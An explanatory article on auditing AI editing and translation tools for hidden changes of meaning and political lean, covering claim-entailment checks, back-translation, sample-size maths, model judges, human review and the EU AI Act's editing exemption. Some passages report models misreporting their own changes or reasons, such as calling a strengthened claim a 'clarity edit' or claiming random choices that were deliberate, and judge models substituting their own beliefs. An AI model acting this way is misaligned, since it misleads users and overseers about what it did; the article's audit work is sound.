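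Comparing the two texts word by word takes little effort and catches every change of wording, but it marks a corrected verb the same way as a cause the model invented. It helps little with a paraphrase, where most words differ, and does not help with a translation. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, contrasts it with methods that first match passages by meaning and then label what the writer added, deleted or replaced.

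Comparing lists of claims is more useful when the wording has changed a lot. The checker breaks both versions into single claims and tests for entailment, which is whether one claim must be true if another is. The test has to run in both directions, from the original to the new version and back.

| Letter | New version | Does the letter support the new version? | Does the new version support the letter? |
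|---|---|---|---|
| Takings are down by a tenth | Takings are down by a tenth as a result | No | Yes |
| The air is probably cleaner | The air is cleaner | No | Yes |
| The author wants a full year of figures | (left out) | – | No |
| The council closed the street to cars | The council banned cars from the street | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows show other changes a model might make. A "no" in the third column means that the model added or strengthened a claim, and a "no" in the fourth means that it dropped or weakened one. A good edit should pass both tests. A summary should pass the first, and the second can be used to list what it left out. The last row passes both tests even though *banned* is harsher than *closed*, so this method can miss a change of framing.

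Long texts rarely pass such tests. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) needed rewritten scientific papers with the same content as the originals, to test software that predicts which papers a conference will accept. None of its 28 whole-paper rewrites passed the checks. Some changed hedges or qualifications about how new the work was, and some confused what the original researchers had intended to do with what they had done. These changes occurred even when all the numbers stayed the same.

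A model that rarely changes a claim can still fail that test on a long paper. If a paper contains 200 claims and the model has a 99% chance of preserving each one, it will preserve all 200 only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The researchers switched to editing and checking one paragraph at a time. In one of their studies, 70.5% of the paragraph edits they could check passed.

### Translating back

People who can't read a translation sometimes have software translate it back into the original language. This can expose a serious error, such as a missing *not*, but two errors can cancel out. If a French translator turns *a mistake* into the harsher *une faute*, a second translator may well turn that back into *a mistake*. The Swedish version of "Poor little thing" that used a word for objects would probably also come back as perfect English.

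Some biases could also cancel out when a text is translated and then translated back. Levit and colleagues found opposite leanings between Hebrew and English, so a Hebrew text translated into English and back could return to its original leaning even though the English version leaned left.

Back-translation also raises false alarms. The German version of Judy's joke about the baths would come back as "First come, first bathed", which looks like a mistranslation of a line about an early bird. Having a second translator compare the translation with the original is more reliable but costs more.

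### Why one text can't reveal a small lean

As an invented example, suppose a model shifts texts on some topic toward "in favour" by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between texts. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 55% of texts move toward "in favour", compared with 50% for a model with no lean. A user who sees one text move that way therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model leans.

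Averaging reduces the noise. The standard error, which measures how far an average typically falls from the true value by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts. Auditors usually want at most a 5% chance of reporting a lean that doesn't exist, and at least an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). The number of texts they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / average shift)²

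The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the figures above, n = 7.84 × (0.15 / 0.02)², or about 440 texts. The number of texts needed rises quickly as the lean gets smaller.

| Average shift | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,760 |

Someone who posted about the topic once a day could notice a reversed opinion on the first day, but would need more than a year to collect 440 examples. Betley and colleagues point out that this is also a problem for developers, because a training method that rewards or penalises one answer at a time cannot measure a bias that shows only when answers are compared.

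Repeating the edit on the same text helps less than adding new texts. Suppose most of the variation comes from differences between texts (a standard deviation of 0.12) and the rest from the model's randomness (0.09), for a combined standard deviation of 0.15. Editing each text five times would reduce the number of texts needed from about 440 to about 315, but would require almost 1,600 edits. Even with unlimited repetition, the auditor would still need about 280 texts.

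Tsirtsis and colleagues sampled up to 200 posts on each side of a topic, so their larger samples were about the right size to detect a lean of 0.02 under these assumptions. A sample of 52, roughly what they had on climate change, could reliably detect only leans of about 0.06 or more.

An auditor who tests many topics will find some leans by chance. If each of 14 separate tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%. Choosing the main topics in advance, or setting a stricter threshold for each test, reduces that risk.

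### Texts that differ only in the side they take

An average shift is hard to interpret if most of the texts come from one side. Let *a* be the average shift for texts in favour of a proposal and *b* the average shift for texts against it, with positive numbers meaning a move toward "in favour". Then

lean = (a + b) / 2

firming = (a − b) / 2

Suppose a = 0.05 for the texts in favour and b = −0.01 for the texts against. The model then has a lean of 0.02 and also makes both sides firmer by 0.03. An auditor who tested only the texts in favour would report a lean of 0.05, and one who tested only the texts against would report −0.01, which is in the wrong direction.

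Equal numbers on each side solve that problem, but the two sides may still differ in other ways, such as how politely they write. To deal with this, the auditor writes matched pairs of texts, which have the same length, tone and sentence structure and differ only in the side they take, and compares what the model does to each. Betley and colleagues used the same logic when they changed one detail of a prompt and left the rest alone. Pairs can also reduce the number of texts needed, because a clumsy sentence that leads the model to word both versions more firmly doesn't affect the estimated lean.

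It is hard to write two letters that differ only in the opinion they express. Replacing *a mistake* with *a success* in the Mill Street letter reverses its opinion, but the bakery's losses then count against the author's view. If the auditor changes the letter so that the bakery's takings rise, the two letters differ in their facts as well as their opinions. A model might also edit one letter more heavily because it was trained on fewer real letters of that kind.

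Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok on a balanced set of posts rather than matched pairs. They took at most one post from each account so that no single author could affect the result much. The pro-life posts could still have been easier to support with context for reasons unrelated to abortion. Their test of X's instructions avoids this problem because it used the same posts each time.

Comparing a model with human editors can show whether its lean is unusual. Ideally, professional editors would work on the same texts under the same instruction. If the model's and the editors' shifts varied equally and independently, detecting a difference of 0.02 between their average shifts would take about 880 texts, because both sets of edits add noise. Writers' later revisions of their own texts are easier to collect but less suitable, since writers may change their minds.

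### When a model is the judge

Scoring so many texts by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a model to do it. Sun and colleagues found that the judging model's own knowledge can distort its verdicts. In one example, a passage says that most sudden tooth pain is treatable at home, and recommends sandpaper for decay and a few drops of motor oil for relief. The question was whether someone could treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the correct answer according to the passage was "Yes".

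The model being tested repeated the passage's advice, including the claim about treatment at home. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked the answer incorrect because the methods were dangerous. That would be a sensible response to a patient, but the judge's task was to check whether the answer matched the one from the passage.

On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common, GPT-4o would have agreed with the annotators on about 45 examples, and they would have agreed with each other on 47 or 48. That is a gap of roughly three examples, so the toothache case is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be worse judges, because GPT-5.2 held the most firm beliefs in their tests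 and did much worse when a passage contradicted them, but they did not test it as a judge.

This kind of error is especially hard to catch when one model checks another's edits. If a letter gives the wrong year for a battle and the editing model silently corrects it, a checking model that has learned the correct year may approve the change and flag a version that kept the author's year.

Opinions create the same difficulty, because models from different families tend to share the same biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this may be because their training data overlap. Choosing a judge model from another company may therefore remove less bias than hoped.

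If a judge rates every text 0.1 too high, the error cancels out when an auditor subtracts the score before an edit from the score after it. The comparison is distorted if the judge's error differs between the two versions, for example because it rates polished prose as more moderate than rough prose with the same opinion. To test for this, an auditor can have people polish some texts without changing the opinions expressed and see whether the judge's scores change.

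Judges can also react to who they think wrote a text. In Betley and colleagues' grading task, all the agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of more capable models. An auditor should therefore hide from the judges which version is the original and which model edited it, though they may still guess from the style.

An auditor can also test the judge by cutting hedges or reversing claims in known places and counting how many of these planted errors the judge finds. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* describes such a test, but notes that none of its checks measures how many naturally occurring changes are missed. Planted errors are often cruder than the ones a model makes when it tries to improve a text.

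### What human readers add, and what they cost

People can recognise sarcasm that a classifier misses, and the author can say whether a new version still expresses their view. Researchers can also measure the automated checks against human judgements.

In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, one of the researchers inspected edits that had already passed the automated checks, without seeing the checkers' verdicts. In two of the groups, all 59 and all 20 edits were valid. That doesn't mean the error rate was zero. If *n* edits all pass inspection, the highest error rate compatible with that result (at 95% confidence) is

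1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reader checks 59 edits and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 4.95%. For 20 edits it is 13.9%, and bringing it below 1% would take 299 edits with no errors. A single reader who helped to design the study may also be more forgiving than an outsider.

Readers also disagree, as they did about the rewritten scientific claims. They have their own opinions about contested topics too, so an auditor should use readers from both sides and not tell them which version is the original.

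If three people score both versions of 440 texts and spend a minute on each version, they need 44 hours in total for one model and one topic. Translations also require scorers who read both languages. It is faster to have a model score every text and have people check a random sample, including texts the model scored as unchanged. The auditor can then estimate the scoring model's error rate and correct the results for it.

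### Limiting what a model can change

Software can prevent some changes rather than detect them afterwards. A word processor might let a model suggest replacements for particular words while the program copies the rest of the text exactly. The user then accepts or rejects each suggestion. In the Mill Street letter, the user could accept *are* and reject *as a result*.

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries that have gone out of date. The software selects the places that need repair, blanks them out and has a model fill in the gaps. The paper warns that this method can still miss unsupported claims or introduce new errors, and recommends human oversight where a summary could affect real decisions.

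Narrow edits can also leave a text inconsistent. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the example of a paper whose dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. Phrases elsewhere in the paper, such as "a few hundred items", are then wrong even though they don't repeat the number. In an audit of recent papers that introduced datasets or benchmarks for language technology, 37.2% contained descriptions that depended on a particular fact without repeating it.

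Kruthof tested models on invented manuscripts in which every sentence was labelled as either needing an update after a change of fact or having to stay as it was. Even the strongest model missed about 30% of the necessary updates. Unlike in grammar correction, the user here wants the content to change. But the test shows why an editor sometimes has to change more than the marked word, and a good tool would suggest those further changes separately.

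The choice of product also matters, because proofreading gives less reason to rewrite an opinion than enhancing a post does, though a proofreader could still change one by mistake. According to a news report that Tsirtsis and colleagues cite, LinkedIn launched a proofreader when it dropped its tool for enhancing posts.

Instructions are easier to add than new software but less dependable. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made many research summaries worse, while naming the property to preserve, such as the degree of certainty, sometimes helped.

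### Asking the model for a list

A user can also ask the model to list everything it changed. The list may help with a long text, but the model generates it the same way as any other answer, so it can omit a change or describe a strengthened claim as a "clarity edit". A word-by-word comparison shows every changed word and can reveal changes missing from the model's list.

Comparing the two versions of a text can't confirm why the model made its changes. The best evidence on whether models report their reasons accurately comes from tasks other than editing, and it is discouraging. When Betley and colleagues asked models to pick leisure activities at random, the models mostly told the user that the choice was random, even when their reasoning indicated that they had deliberately picked the one they preferred. Models can be more accurate about which words they changed than about why, since they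 have both versions in front of them, but a model's claim that it kept the meaning still needs checking.

It makes sense to ask the model to list specific changes, such as every hedge it removed and every causal claim it added, with the old and new wording side by side. The user can then check each change without trusting the model's explanation of why it made them.

### The editing exemption in EU law

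Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The duty doesn't apply where a system only helps with standard editing or doesn't "substantially alter" the input or its meaning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) explain where the line falls.

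| Task | Examples in the guidelines | Does the output need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Grammar correction and minor polishing that leaves meaning and style unchanged | No |
| Translation | AI translations of text | No |
| Paraphrase | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Summary | AI summaries of text | Yes |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They list translations as exempt regardless of how faithful they are, which is generous because translations often alter tone. For edits, the exemption depends on whether the change affects the text's "meaning, style or intent", which must be judged case by case. A grammar correction that reverses an argument would presumably lose the exemption, but the provider would first have to notice the reversal.

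Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported that this grace period had ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

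A mark on a text indicates that AI was probably involved, but not what it changed. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's plans for a watermark in future Claude models, which will be invisible to readers and will show how likely it is that Claude helped to write a text. The European Commission says that providers don't have to keep a full record of where content came from and how it was modified. Someone who detects a mark on a summary will know to be careful, but will still need the source text to find out what is missing.

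Organisations that publish text to inform the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. A spelling check doesn't count as review. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as polishing a post about local traffic, are exempt.

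### Does the law miss this kind of influence?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law is unlikely to prevent the harm that biased edits could cause. Their paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date, but most of the argument doesn't depend on that. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their tests. They argue it is unclear whether providers must test for bias in edits or tell anyone about it. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess "systemic risks", but a slight change to a user's opinion is probably too small to count as one. Stricter rules apply to systems intended to influence elections, but a tool for improving posts isn't meant to do that.

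The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has similar limits. It requires very large platforms to assess risks to civic debate and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased edits could affect both, but say researchers would first need to establish a causal link. In an announcement with colleagues, Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, calls this a form of influence "the law has yet to catch up with".

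The argument is strongest on disclosure, because readers can't tell from an "AI was involved" label whether a text leans toward one side. It is weaker on harm, because the evidence that small shifts move public opinion comes from simulations, and a regulator may reasonably wait for a demonstrated effect. Requiring providers to test for a lean would be a smaller step than penalising them for one, and would produce some of the missing evidence.

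Outside auditors can already test any model that is open to the public, but a platform's instructions may change how the model edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace most of Grok's tilt to one line because X had published its instructions for Grok. They wrote the prompts themselves for their experiment on improving posts. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms. An audit of real edits would need both the users' drafts and the versions the model returned.
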